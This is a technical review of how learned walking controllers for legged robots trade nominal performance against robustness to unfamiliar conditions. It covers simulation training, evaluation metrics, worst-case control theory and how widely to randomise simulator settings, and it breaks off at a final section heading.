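# The trade-off between in-distribution performance and out-of-distribution robustness in learned robot controllers

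## Background: how walking controllers are trained and tested

A legged robot's locomotion controller is the software that sets the position of every joint many times a second to keep the robot balanced and moving where its operator steers it. Engineers long built these controllers by hand from simplified physical models. Many now train a neural network by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error in which an algorithm rates each action with a numerical reward and makes high-reward actions more likely. Roboticists call the trained network a policy.

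Training usually takes place in a physics simulator, which covers only some range of loads, surfaces and motor strengths. In-distribution (ID) performance is how well the robot walks under conditions like those in training, and out-of-distribution (OOD) robustness is how well it copes with conditions that training left out. Improving one often worsens the other. A controller closely tuned to the simulated range may fall under a heavy load, while one made robust to unfamiliar conditions may walk slowly or stiffly across an ordinary floor.

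### From simulator to robot

Locomotion controllers are now widely trained entirely in simulation, according to *Advances, challenges, and opportunities for legged robots* (Frey, Mattamala and colleagues, 2026). The simulator runs thousands of copies of the robot at once on a single graphics card. *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues, 2021) used 4,096 copies of a four-legged robot called ANYmal to train a policy for flat ground in under four minutes and one for stairs and rough ground in under twenty. *Rapid Locomotion via Reinforcement Learning* (Margolis, Yang and colleagues, 2022) simulated 400 million time steps, or about 92 days of walking, for the smaller MIT Mini Cheetah in less than three hours.

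Every simulated copy of the robot goes through the same loop. In the training framework *mjlab* (Zakka, Liao and colleagues, 2026), the policy receives the body's orientation and rotation, the joint angles and velocities, its own previous output and a velocity command, such as one metre per second forward. It outputs an action, and the simulator advances the physics by a fraction of a second. The framework then checks for falls, computes the reward, restarts any robot that has fallen or run out of time, and occasionally pushes one.

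The reward is a weighted sum, and most of it is for obeying the velocity command. Rudin and colleagues score the velocity error $e$, in metres per second, as

$$\phi(e) = \exp(-\|e\|^2 / 0.25)$$

so perfect tracking earns 1 at each step, an error of 0.1 m/s earns 0.96, an error of 0.5 m/s earns 0.37 and standing still under a 1 m/s command earns 0.02. Smaller terms penalise bouncing, large torques, jerky changes of target and collisions, and one term favours longer steps. Margolis and colleagues followed this design closely.

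The learning algorithm is usually proximal policy optimisation (PPO). PPO collects a batch of experience with the current policy, then makes actions that turned out better than expected more likely and the others less likely. A clip removes any incentive to change an action's probability by more than a set fraction. PPO then discards the batch and collects a new one with the updated policy. Discarding data matters little when it comes from a simulator, and *Bridging the Gap* (Sabatini, Li and Hutter, 2026) calls PPO the de facto standard for legged robots. Sabatini, Li and Hutter also modified soft actor-critic, an algorithm that reuses old data, until it matched PPO on seven robots, so the field relies on PPO partly out of habit.

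The policy does not usually command the motors' torques directly. It outputs a target angle for each joint, and a proportional-derivative (PD) controller, which acts like a spring and a damper, turns the target into a torque:

$$\tau = K_p\,(q_{\text{target}} - q) - K_d\,\dot{q}$$

Here $q$ is the joint's angle and $\dot{q}$ its velocity. *GRAM* (Queeney, Cai and colleagues, 2024), whose experiments on the four-legged Unitree Go2 robot recur in later sections, updates the targets 50 times a second and the torques 200 times a second, with $K_p = 25$ and $K_d = 0.5$. A stationary joint 0.1 radian (about six degrees) short of its target therefore receives 2.5 newton-metres of torque. Frey and colleagues note that position targets make exploration easier during training. Position targets also make the motion depend on the robot's physical condition. Under a heavier load, the same targets leave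 the legs sagging further, so the policy has to output different targets to walk at the same height.

After training, engineers copy the frozen network to the robot. They call this zero-shot transfer if the robot does no further learning. To help the policy transfer, Rudin and colleagues randomized the floor friction for each simulated robot, added noise to the sensor readings and pushed the robots every ten seconds. The policy still lost some performance on the real robot, whose terrain map was worse than the simulated one. The problems appeared mainly at high speed, so they capped the robot's speed at 0.6 m/s.

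### Contexts, and what counts as out of distribution

Reinforcement learning models a task as a Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to another under each action, and a reward. *Contextual Markov Decision Processes* (Hallak, Di Castro and Mannor, 2015) extended this to a family of processes that share states and actions, where a fixed and possibly hidden parameter, the context, determines which process applies. Its motivating example was a website whose visitors differ in age and gender. For a walking robot, the context $c$ consists of the physical parameters that determine its dynamics in an episode, such as payload, friction and motor strength.

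Hallak and colleagues allow the reward to vary with the context too. Queeney and colleagues hold the reward fixed and let only the dynamics vary, which suits a robot that has one job under many conditions. They score a policy $\pi$ in context $c$ by its expected return:

$$J(\pi, c) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \cdots \;\middle|\; \pi, c\,\right]$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the walks the policy could produce in that context, $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and the discount $\gamma$, a little below 1, makes early rewards count more. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and 50 steps a second, a reward two seconds away counts about a third as much as an immediate one.

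The designer trains on a set of contexts $\mathcal{C}_{\text{ID}}$. The remaining contexts are $\mathcal{C}_{\text{OOD}} = \mathcal{C} \setminus \mathcal{C}_{\text{ID}}$, where $\mathcal{C}$ is the set of all possible contexts. Queeney and colleagues aim for a single policy that maximises $J(\pi, c)$ for every $c$ in both sets. This goal is better read as an aspiration, since the robot cannot measure $c$ directly and the best gait for one context is seldom the best for another.

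Their simulated tests show what the labels mean in practice:

| Quantity | Nominal | In distribution | Near OOD test | Far OOD test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added payload | 0 kg | −1 to 3 kg | 6 kg | 9 kg |
| Motor strength (each of 12 joints) | 1.0 | 0.8 to 1.2 | – | – |
| Friction multiple | 1.0 | 0.05 to 4.5 | – | – |
| Joint angle bias | 0 rad | −0.1 to 0.1 rad | – | – |
| Slope | flat | flat | 5° | 10° |
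| Ground roughness | smooth | smooth | 5 cm | 10 cm |
| Joints | all working | all working | back hip frozen | random joint frozen |

Nominal dynamics are one point inside the ID range, and nominal performance is performance at that point. A robot with 2 kg on its back and motors at 90% of their standard strength is off nominal but still in distribution. A context is out of distribution if any one quantity is outside its range. No formal threshold separates "near" from "far", and Queeney and colleagues chose the test values by hand as moderate and more difficult variations. Slope has no training range to measure distance from, because every simulated robot trained on flat, solid ground.

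A robot can also count as in-distribution even though the policy is unlikely to have trained on one like it. Suppose the simulator draws the twelve motor strengths independently and uniformly from 0.8 to 1.2. The chance that all twelve fall below 0.84 is one in a trillion, so training could run for years without simulating a robot whose motors are all that weak. On a real robot, a drop in battery voltage might weaken all the motors at once.

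Whether a condition is out of distribution thus depends on the training set. Margolis and colleagues varied motor strength only from 90% to 110%, so a motor at 85% strength is outside their training range but inside that of Queeney and colleagues. When Queeney and colleagues retrained their policies with payloads of up to 9 kg, the 9 kg test went from far OOD to ID, and the ranking of the methods changed too.

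A real robot on a flat floor may already be outside the set, because simulators get several things wrong at once. *Sim-to-Real Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Bipedal Locomotion* (2025) lists the main sources of error as the robot's dynamics and actuation, contact and terrain, and sensing. Some of these, such as motor lag, are not in the table above, so sampling from its ranges cannot reproduce them. *Towards bridging the gap* (2025) reports that policies trained without a model of the actuators can fail even at low speeds. In *Simulator Adaptation for Sim-to-Real Learning of Legged Locomotion via Proprioceptive Distribution Matching* (2026), a policy trained in the standard simulator to walk on hind legs drifted badly on an unmodified robot, mostly when stepping sideways. Queeney and colleagues saw a milder effect. The policy that did best in simulation under familiar dynamics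 was the slowest of three on hardware, even in the nominal trial. They attribute this to the gap between simulator and robot, which fits the result, though slowness alone does not prove that a context is unfamiliar.

### Measuring performance

Frey and colleagues describe the certification of learned walking controllers as an open problem, so the case for any of them rests on trials.

The normalised return is the usual measure of performance in simulation. Queeney and colleagues compute it by running episodes of up to 20 seconds, adding up the velocity-tracking reward and rescaling the total to between 0 and 1. On hardware they use the success rate, the share of trials in which the robot reaches a goal six metres away. Rudin and colleagues defined success differently, counting a simulated robot as successful if it crossed the terrain without its body touching anything.

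Tracking error compares the robot's actual velocity with the commanded velocity and leaves out the reward's other terms. *Chrono-Gymnasium* (2026), a simulation framework, records the mean squared error along each horizontal axis. *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (2026) reports the root-mean-square error, which is about 0.2 m/s in the forward direction for its best setting. Queeney and colleagues measured time to goal over the six metres at a commanded speed of 1 m/s. They reported times only for the scenarios that every policy finished, since a robot that falls has no finishing time.

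These measures can rank policies differently. For example, a cautious policy might always stay upright but walk at 0.5 m/s when commanded to walk at 1 m/s, while a bold one tracks the command perfectly but falls halfway through 30% of its episodes. If return counts only the undiscounted velocity-tracking reward over 1,000 steps, the cautious policy earns about 370 points per episode and the bold one averages 850. The bold policy therefore has the higher return, but it completes only 70% of episodes without a fall, compared with 100% for the cautious one. Both rankings are correct, and the choice between the policies depends on how harmful a fall is. The reward function includes only the designer's rough guess at that.

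The shape of the reward also understates small speed errors. Walking steadily 0.15 m/s slower than a 1 m/s command reduces the tracking reward by about 9%, but makes a six-metre walk take about 18% longer. Small differences in return between high-scoring controllers can therefore correspond to visible differences in how the robot walks.

Published results show similar gaps. *LocoMuJoCo* (2026) compares three learning algorithms on a simulated humanoid that imitates recorded motions. Episodes lasted about as long under all three, around 900 to 925 steps out of 1,000, but the returns were about 1,530, 1,260 and 1,080. Episode length alone would have made the algorithms look nearly equal. In *Learning Risk-Aware Quadrupedal Locomotion using Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2023), an operator commands the robot to climb a large step. The robot climbs it with a bold setting but not with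 a cautious one. Whether the cautious behavior counts as a success depends on whether the test measures avoiding falls or following commands.

Success rates on hardware are also estimated from few trials. Queeney and colleagues ran five trials per scenario for each method, and five successes out of five are compatible, at the usual 95% level, with a true success rate of 55%. In *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (2024), two robot-arm policies succeeded in 13 and 14 of 20 attempts but failed in different ways and from different starting positions.

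The conditions in which a controller is tested matter as much as the metric used. Zhao, Sigaud and colleagues (2019), in *Investigating Generalisation in Continuous Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested standard algorithms on simulated robots whose parameters, such as mass, differed from those in training. Selecting an algorithm by its training return led to the wrong choice for the changed conditions. Lee (2026), in *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics*, advises tracking return and success together, in both training and held-out conditions, because reward can rise when a controller is exploiting a loophole.

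### The families of method

Six approaches to the trade-off recur in the literature, and designers often combine them.

- Domain randomisation trains one policy over many randomly drawn simulator settings.
- Mixed training keeps some of the experience under nominal dynamics while the rest includes disturbances.
- Contextual reinforcement learning gives the policy the context during training and, on the robot, an estimate of it from recent sensor readings and actions.
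- Robust reinforcement learning trains for the worst case over a set of possible dynamics, usually against an adversary, a second learned policy that disturbs the robot so as to lower its return.
- Risk-averse training optimises a chosen fraction of the worst outcomes, and Zeng and Dixit (2025), in *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Bandit-Based Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion*, train a family of such policies and select among them on the robot by the returns each one earns.
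- Uncertainty-triggered fallback, the idea behind GRAM, moves the policy towards robust behaviour when recent motion looks unlike anything in training.

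## Why robustness can cost performance in ordinary conditions

The families of method differ first of all in what they maximise, and three objectives cover most of them. In each, $J(\pi, c)$ is the return of policy $\pi$ in context $c$, as before. The average-case objective is the mean return over the contexts that the simulator draws in training:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{c \sim \mathcal{C}_{\text{ID}}}\left[J(\pi, c)\right]$$

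Plain domain randomisation maximises this, so a common context counts for more than a rare one. The worst-case objective keeps only the lowest return in the training set:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \min_{c \in \mathcal{C}_{\text{ID}}} J(\pi, c)$$

Robust reinforcement learning aims at this, and here the frequency of a context no longer matters. The known-context objective allows a different policy for every context:

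$$\max_{\pi_c}\; J(\pi_c, c) \quad \text{for each } c \in \mathcal{C}_{\text{ID}}$$

The optimal policy for each context requires the robot to know that context, meaning its payload, friction and motor strength. Contextual reinforcement learning approximates this policy by estimating the context. No policy that lacks the context can outperform the optimal policy in any context, so the optimal policy's performance is an upper bound for the other two.

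### A worked example

Suppose a designer can tune only one number, a caution setting $u$, where a higher value might mean a wider stance and shorter steps. The best setting, $c$, is 0 for a light load and 1 for a heavy one, and the policy's reward is $1 - (u - c)^2$.

If 90% of training episodes have a light load, the average return is $0.9(1 - u^2) + 0.1(1 - (1-u)^2)$, which peaks at $u = 0.1$. The robot does very well with a light load and badly with a heavy one. Maximizing the worst-case return instead gives $u = 0.5$, where the return is the same for both loads. A policy that receives $c$ as input can set $u = c$ and earn 1 every time.

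| Policy | $u$ | Light load | Heavy load | Average (90% light) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light load only | 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.90 |
| Best average | 0.1 | 0.99 | 0.19 | 0.91 |
| Best worst case | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Knows the load | $c$ | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

A designer can also maximize a weighted sum of the objectives, with weight $1 - \lambda$ on the return under the light load, taken as nominal, and weight $\lambda$ on the worst-case return. The sum is highest at $u = \lambda$ until $\lambda$ reaches 0.5. Beyond that, the best $u$ stays at 0.5, because any more caution would make the light load the worse case. Compared with $u = 0$, setting $\lambda = 0.25$ lowers the light-load return by 0.06 and raises the heavy-load return by 0.44. Increasing $\lambda$ from 0.25 to 0.5 lowers the light-load return by another 0.19 and raises the heavy-load return by only a further 0.31.

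Small changes toward robustness barely reduce the light-load return because it is flat around its peak, while the heavy-load return is still rising steeply. The same holds wherever the nominal optimum is a smooth peak, but not where it lies at a limit. For example, a robot already running as fast as its motors allow loses speed with even slightly more caution.

The measured loss of performance also depends on the score. The velocity-tracking reward understates small losses of speed, so the performance lost to a little caution looks smaller in returns than in direct measurements of speed.

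If the robot carries a load with $c = 2$, heavier than any in training, the best-average policy earns −2.61 and the worst-case policy earns −1.25. The worst-case policy does better, but its guarantee covered only $c = 0$ and $c = 1$. An adaptive policy sets $u$ to its estimate $\hat{c}$ and earns $1 - (\hat{c} - 2)^2$. It earns 1 if the estimator extrapolates correctly to 2, 0 if the estimate stays at 1, the heaviest load in training, and −3 if the unfamiliar motion produces an estimate of 0, the value for a light load. The adaptive policy beats the worst-case policy only if $\hat{c}$ falls between 0.5 and 3.5, which training does not guarantee.

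The designer could instead add $c = 2$ to the training set. The worst-case optimum then moves to $u = 1$, which raises the return at $c = 2$ from −1.25 to 0 but lowers the light-load return from 0.75 to 0. In general, if the right level of caution ranges from 0 to $C$, worst-case training reduces the light-load return by $C^2/4$ from its maximum, so doubling $C$ quadruples the reduction.

### Inherent and removable costs

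The loss in the example occurs because the policy cannot tell the two loads apart and must use the same value of $u$ for both. More training would not help, but information about the load would let the policy choose a suitable value for each. A walking robot gets this information within a few steps, because a heavy load makes its legs sag, so the conflict is greatest just after the load changes.

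Training in practice adds other losses. In *Learning Robotic Policy with Imagined Transition*, Xiao, Lyu and colleagues (2025) found that the more widely they randomised the simulator for a four-legged robot, the lower the return at convergence. The resulting policies also carried the body lower, as a precaution against disturbances. They attribute the lower return partly to the robot's inability to observe all of its physical parameters, which is the conflict in the example. Randomisation also enlarges the space that the learning algorithm must explore, and a better algorithm might overcome that. Losses from unstable adversarial training or from a network too small to represent many gaits could also be removed, by stabilising the training or enlarging the network.

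An experiment can roughly separate the performance lost to training across a wide range of contexts from the performance lost to not knowing the current one. A designer trains a specialist for one context, an informed network that receives the true context across the whole range, and a blind network that covers the same range without receiving it. If the informed network performs worse than the specialist in the specialist's context, the difference comes from training. The further drop from the informed network to the blind one may overstate the loss from not knowing the context, because the blind network may also be poorly trained.

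*On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* (Li, Lv and colleagues, 2025) shows how large the avoidable loss in performance can be. The study considered only small errors in the robot's observations that leave the best action unchanged. Under that restriction, the same policy is optimal with and without an adversary, so robustness should not reduce performance. Yet training against the strongest adversary lowered the return without these errors on all four simulated robots, by 32% on the one-legged Hopper, 56% on the two-legged Walker2d, 72% on HalfCheetah and 68% on the four-legged Ant.

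Li and colleagues attribute this loss of performance to the shape of the optimisation problem. A strong adversary sharply lowers the score of every fragile policy, which creates low-scoring regions between the good solutions and leaves gradient-based training stuck at poor ones. Even in a toy problem, about a third of the starting policies ended at a poor solution. Li and colleagues then used a milder adversary, which looks for the observation error that most changes the policy's actions, and mixed in some ordinary training. The undisturbed return rose to 20% above that of standard training on Hopper, matched it on Walker2d, and came within 4% on HalfCheetah and 7% on Ant. The return under the worst attack stayed far above that of standard training on all four.

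So most of the apparent performance loss from robustness in those experiments came from flaws in the training method. The experiments do not measure how much loss is inherent for a robot with an unknown payload, because the restriction on observation errors excluded the conflict that causes it.

Worst-case training can also lose performance when policies tie on their worst case. Suppose one training surface is so slippery that no policy can earn a return above 0.3 on it. A policy that earns 0.3 there and 0.9 on dry floor then ties with one that crawls everywhere and earns 0.3 on both. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) states the general result that every solution of the worst-case problem is weakly Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy does strictly better in every context. At least one solution is also fully Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well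 in every context and better in at least one, but the other solutions may not be. Breaking ties by average return recovers the dry-floor performance without lowering the worst-case return.

Nominal and worst-case performance conflict little when the dynamics can change only slightly. *Robust Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes* (2026) proves that some policy that is optimal under the nominal dynamics comes within $\sigma H_0$ of the best achievable worst case, where $\sigma H_0$ is the scale of the perturbation. In the caution example, if the right caution varies only between 0 and 0.1, the nominal policy has a worst-case return of 0.99 and the best possible is 0.9975, so robust training can add little. The guarantee is weaker for large changes, such as a 9 kg load on a robot that trained with at most 3 kg.

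### The trade-off in linear-quadratic control

Control theory has a setting in which the trade-off can be calculated exactly. In linear-quadratic control the next state is a linear function of the present state and action, and the controller pays a cost that is quadratic in both. Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Performance-Robustness Tradeoffs in Adversarially Robust Control and Estimation*, add two disturbances:

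$$x_{t+1} = A x_t + B a_t + w_t + \delta_t$$

Let $x_t$ be the state, $a_t$ the action, $w_t$ zero-mean random noise, and $\delta_t$ a push chosen by an adversary that sees everything up to the present step. The controller minimises the long-run average of $x_t^\top Q x_t + a_t^\top R a_t - \gamma^2 \|\delta_t\|^2$, while the adversary maximises it. The $\gamma$ term penalises the adversary for pushing. When $\gamma$ is very large, the adversary gains almost nothing by pushing, and the result is essentially the ordinary controller, which is optimal under noise alone. As $\gamma$ falls, the pushes grow and the controller becomes more robust, down to a limit $\gamma_\infty$ below which no controller can keep this average finite.

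The formulas are simple enough to work by hand in one dimension. Let $x$ be a robot's sideways drift from its line, and let $A$, $B$, $Q$, $R$ and the noise variance all equal 1. The best controller corrects a fixed fraction $k$ of the drift at each step, and the worst disturbance is a steady push to one side, such as from a side slope.

| $\gamma$ | Fraction corrected, $k$ | Average cost, noise only | Cost under a steady unit push |
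|---|---|---|---|
| Infinite (ordinary controller) | 0.62 | 1.618 | 3.62 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 1.627 | 3.21 |
| 2 | 0.76 | 1.673 | 2.74 |
| Approaching 1.41 ($\gamma_\infty$) | 1.00 | 2.000 | 2.00 |

Here too, the first reductions in $\gamma$ raise the ordinary cost only slightly. Lowering $\gamma$ to 3 raises the ordinary cost by 0.5% and cuts the cost of a steady push by 11%. Lowering it as far as possible raises the ordinary cost by 24% and cuts the cost of the push by 45%. Robust control can require stronger corrections, as it does in this system, and the extra effort raises the cost in ordinary conditions.

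Lee and colleagues prove upper and lower bounds on the extra nominal cost for general linear systems. Both bounds shrink in proportion to $\gamma^{-4}$, so at large $\gamma$, doubling $\gamma$ cuts the extra cost about sixteenfold. The extra cost is quadratic in the difference between the robust and nominal controllers' gains, which is also why the first steps toward robustness add little cost. That difference shrinks roughly as $\gamma^{-2}$, and squaring it gives the fourth power.

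The upper bound also grows when the system is poorly controllable, meaning that the actions have little influence over some direction of the state. The lower bound grows when disturbances easily excite the state under the ordinary controller. A shorter first version, *Performance-Robustness Tradeoffs in Adversarially Robust Linear-Quadratic Control* (2022), tested the first effect on a two-dimensional system with adjustable controllability. As controllability fell, the ordinary and robust controllers both performed worse, and the gap between them widened. On a linear model of a Boeing 747's flight, however, the robust controller performed about as well as the ordinary one under plain noise. In the 2023 paper, poor observation also worsened the trade-off. For a controller that balances a pole by camera, the trade-off became more severe as the camera fixed on a lower point of the pole, which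 reveals less about its motion.

By analogy, a legged robot should face a steeper trade-off when its motors are near their limits or its feet have little grip, since its actions then have less effect. The same should hold for a blind robot that must guess its payload from joint angles. This is an extrapolation, because few of the assumptions hold for walking:

- The theorems for control need linear dynamics that do not change with time. A leg's dynamics change abruptly whenever a foot lands or lifts, and a foot can push on the ground but not pull on it.
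- They need a quadratic cost. The tracking reward is roughly quadratic near perfect tracking but levels off at large errors, and a fall ends the episode.
- They assume that the controller sees the whole state. A real robot does not measure its payload or the friction under its feet.
- The disturbance must be an added push of limited average power. A shove fits this description fairly well, but a payload changes how the robot responds to its own actions.

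Lee and colleagues show that in the noise-free case the worst adversary is equivalent to a change in the dynamics that multiplies $A$ and $B$ by a common matrix. A weak motor would shrink $B$ and leave $A$ unchanged, so the theory covers some changes in dynamics but not the kind that matters most for robots.

Robustness can even lower the cost in ordinary conditions if the designer's model of those conditions is poor. In *The Price of Distributional Robustness in Linear Quadratic Control*, Martin and Belgioioso (2026) consider a designer who knows the linear dynamics but has only samples of the noise. The controller guards against every noise distribution within a chosen distance, or radius, of those samples. They compare its true cost, meaning its cost under the true noise distribution, with that of a controller designed using that distribution. They prove that, with high probability and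 enough samples, the extra cost grows at most linearly with the radius when the radius is small and at most quadratically when it is larger. In simulations with only 50 or 100 samples, a small radius reduced the true cost because the non-robust controller had overfit the samples. With many samples, any increase in the radius made the controller worse.

The result concerns zero-mean noise in a known system, whereas the dynamics in a robot's simulator are slightly wrong. Still, the mechanism would help explain why the policy that did best in simulation in the GRAM experiments was the slowest in the real robot's nominal trial. A policy that fits the simulator's version of a flat floor too closely is like the controller with 50 samples.

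### Tracing the curve

Solving the problem for a range of $\gamma$ values and plotting nominal cost against worst-case cost gives a trade-off curve like the one tabulated above. Varying other parameters gives similar curves. *The Distributionally Robust Infinite-Horizon LQR* (2024) varies the radius instead. At zero radius the controller is the ordinary one, called $H_2$, and as the radius grows without limit it approaches the worst-case controller, called $H_\infty$. *Optimal Infinite-Horizon Mixed H2/H∞ Control* (2024) describes mixed control, which picks the controller with the lowest average cost among those that meet a worst-case limit.

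A different curve plots the cost of a single finished policy against the adversary's penalty $\gamma$. *Minimax Iterative Dynamic Game* (Ogunmolu, Gans and Summers, 2017) holds the policy fixed and retrains only the adversary, with a smaller $\gamma$ each time. The cost stays near its undisturbed level while $\gamma$ is large, then climbs as $\gamma$ shrinks. The value of $\gamma$ at which the cost becomes unacceptable measures the policy's robustness, and a lower value means a more robust policy. In the drift example, the ordinary controller's cost becomes infinite once $\gamma$ falls to about 1.90, while the most robust controller's cost stays finite until $\gamma$ falls to 1.41.

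This test suits robots better because it does not require linear dynamics. Ogunmolu and colleagues evaluated their methods on a wheeled robot steering to a goal. However, their algorithm approximates the dynamics as linear around one trajectory at a time, and foot impacts are hard to approximate that way. It also finds only a locally worst disturbance, so a stronger adversary might exist and the measured robustness may overstate the true robustness.

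### Limiting the return given up

A weight such as $\lambda$ or $\gamma$ has no obvious unit, and a designer may prefer to decide in advance how much ordinary performance to sacrifice. Jarne Ornia, Romao and colleagues (2022), in *Observational Robustness and Invariances in Reinforcement Learning via Lexicographic Objectives*, do this by ranking the objectives. If $J^*$ is the best achievable return, the policy must first satisfy

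$$J^* - J(\pi) \le \epsilon$$

and among the policies that do, training looks for the most robust. In the caution example, with the light load as nominal, a tolerance of $\epsilon = 0.01$ gives $u = 0.1$ and raises the heavy-load return from 0 to 0.19. A tolerance of 0.25 gives the worst-case solution.

Jarne Ornia and colleagues call a policy robust if it loses little return when noisy observations make it act on the wrong state. A policy that ignores its sensors and behaves the same in every state is perfectly robust by this definition, so they also require a minimum return. Their algorithm penalises the policy for behaving differently in a state and in a randomly chosen nearby one, and it adjusts the strength of the penalty to keep the return above that minimum.

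The experiments used small grid worlds and set the floor at 99% of the best return. In one, where an agent crosses a room containing lava, standard training gave a return of 0.95 without noise and 0.50 with strong noise, while the ranked version gave 0.93 and 0.92. The noise-free loss of 0.02 is more than the tolerance allows, so the floor held only approximately. In a room with moving obstacles, the ranked version raised the return under strong noise from 0.23 to 0.77 without lowering the noise-free return.

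*A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does the reverse, maximising the ordinary return at each update without letting the worst-case return fall below its previous value. The better choice depends on which limit the robot's owner can specify. A warehouse operator may know how much slower the robot can acceptably walk, while the owner of an expensive robot may care more about a limit on falls.

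The convergence proof of Jarne Ornia and colleagues assumes a finite number of states, each of which the agent keeps revisiting under any policy, and a base algorithm that converges. A legged robot has continuous states, and PPO with a neural network is not guaranteed in general to find the best policy. When the base algorithm finds a local optimum, the proof guarantees only a local optimum. More seriously, the proof covers errors in what the robot senses but not changes in how it moves, and protecting against the first can make it harder to handle the second. A policy that is insensitive to small differences in sensor readings is less affected by noise, but a blind robot can detect that it is carrying a heavy load only from small differences in its joint readings.

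## Choosing how widely to randomise the simulator

The most common protection against changes that affect how the robot moves, such as a heavier load or a slippery floor, is domain randomisation. Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2018) used it in *Sim-to-Real* on the Minitaur, a four-legged robot with eight motors. At the start of each training episode, the simulator drew a value for each randomised parameter uniformly from its range and held it fixed for the episode. The policy did not receive these values, so it had to learn one way of walking that worked across the ranges.

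Today's lists look much the same. *SSR* (2026), a controller for a humanoid with a depth camera, randomises many of the same quantities:

| Parameter | Minitaur (2018) | Humanoid (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Body mass | 80% to 120% | 2 kg less to 12.5 kg more |
| Motor strength | 80% to 120% | 80% to 120% |
| Ground friction | 0.5 to 1.25 | 0.2 to 1.25 |
| Delay | 0 to 40 ms | 0 to 2 control steps |
| Rotational inertia | 50% to 150% | – |
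| Battery voltage | 14.0 to 16.8 V | – |
| Centre of mass of the body | – | shifted by up to 10 cm |
| Pushes | 130 to 220 N for 0.06 s, every 1.2 s | up to 0.4 m/s, every 12 s |

A randomisation range need not be centred on the robot's nominal value. For example, the simulated humanoid weighs on average about 5 kg more than the real one does unloaded.

Some quantities are also related, and drawing them independently distorts the training set. *Autonomous Trail Racing with a Bicycle Robot* (2026) describes an example in the simulation framework Isaac Lab. The standard routine separately draws static friction, which resists the start of a slide, and dynamic friction, which slows a slide under way. It then lowers any dynamic value that exceeds the static one, because this does not happen on real surfaces. If both have the same range, half of the simulated floors end up with two identical values.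 The bicycle's designers instead draw the dynamic value first and then a static value from the part of the range above it.

### Why both extremes lose

Randomised training maximises the average return over the randomisation ranges, so changing their half-width $w$ changes both the training objective and the variety of experience.

In the caution example, let $c$ be the caution that a robot needs and $u$ the caution that the policy uses. The nominal simulated robot has $c = 0$, and training draws $c$ uniformly from $-w$ to $w$. Too little caution is worse than too much in walking, because an under-cautious robot falls while an over-cautious one is slow. Suppose that an excess of caution lowers return by $(u-c)^2$ and a shortfall lowers it by $4(u-c)^2$. The best setting is then $u = w/3$, so the policy grows more cautious as the range widens, and its nominal return falls by $w^2/9$. If an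 excess and an equal shortfall lowered return by the same amount, the best $u$ would stay at 0 and widening the range would not reduce nominal return.

Suppose too that the simulator is slightly wrong and the real robot needs $c = 0.5$:

| Half-width $w$ | Caution $u$ | Return on the nominal simulated robot | Return on the real robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.96 | 0.64 |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
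| 2.7 | 0.9 | 0.19 | 0.84 |

The controller trained on the narrow range scores best in the simulator and worst on the robot. The wide range easily covers the robot, but it includes so many unlikely cases that the controller becomes too cautious. An intermediate width does best, and the right width depends on how wrong the simulator is, which the designer does not know in advance. If the real robot needed less caution than the simulated one, any widening would make performance on the robot worse.

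A test on TOCABI, a humanoid 180 cm tall that weighs about 100 kg, produced the same ordering. It appears in an appendix to *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection*, whose main subject is a different method that perturbs the joint torques directly. Three sets of ranges gave three policies:

| | Narrow | Reference | Wide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friction, link mass and motor inertia (multiple of nominal) | 0.8 to 1.2 | 0.6 to 1.4 | 0.4 to 1.6 |
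| Added joint damping (N·m·s/rad) | 0 to 1.5 | 0 to 2.9 | 0 to 4.0 |
| Motor torque constant | ±10% | ±20% | ±30% |
| Delay | 0 to 5 ms | 0 to 10 ms | 0 to 15 ms |
| Forward tracking error (m/s) | 0.345 | 0.201 | 0.265 |

The narrow ranges raised the forward error by 71% over the reference and the wide ones by 32%. Sideways and turning errors hardly changed.

The appendix does not name the test environment. Its reference error, 0.2013 m/s, is identical to the one in the main text for a nominal test at a commanded 0.8 m/s in MuJoCo, a different physics simulator from the one used in training. All three errors therefore most likely come from MuJoCo, with parameters set to the best estimate of the real robot. MuJoCo computes contacts and joint forces differently from the training simulator, so even its nominal robot may lie outside a narrow training range, which would help explain the narrow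 policy's poor result.

The ordering is more trustworthy than the sizes of the errors. In another nominal test in the same study, policies trained with the reference ranges averaged 0.42 m/s under a 0.8 m/s command. If the command was constant in both tests, an average shortfall of 0.38 m/s cannot occur with a root-mean-square error of 0.20 m/s, so the tests must have differed somehow. The three settings also changed nearly every range at once, so the test cannot show which parameter made performance worse.

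### Telling too narrow from too wide

A poor result on the robot could mean that the randomisation range is too narrow or too wide. To tell which, the designer needs to compare the policy's score in the training simulator, under nominal dynamics, with that of a specialist policy trained without randomisation.

A policy trained on too narrow a range comes close to the specialist in the training simulator but loses much of its performance on the robot, where its failures tend to be abrupt, such as stumbles or oscillation. A policy trained on too wide a range trails the specialist in the training simulator and loses little more on the robot, where it is steady but slow or imprecise. A second simulator can stand in for the robot in the early rounds, though it misses any effect that both simulators leave out. The published TOCABI figures come from only one environment, so their only support for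 the labels "narrow" and "wide" is that the error rose in both directions.

In *HuMBLE* (2026), which trains humanoids to imitate recorded human motion, the randomisation was at first too narrow in one respect. Some policies kept their ankles stiff, which caused no trouble in simulation but often made the real robot stumble when a foot landed at an unexpected angle. *HuMBLE* addressed this by randomising the roughness of the ground, and left the robot's other ranges unchanged. It also guards against randomising too widely by starting training on a flat surface, so that the policy learns the style of the motion before the disturbances begin.

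### What the early quadruped experiments found

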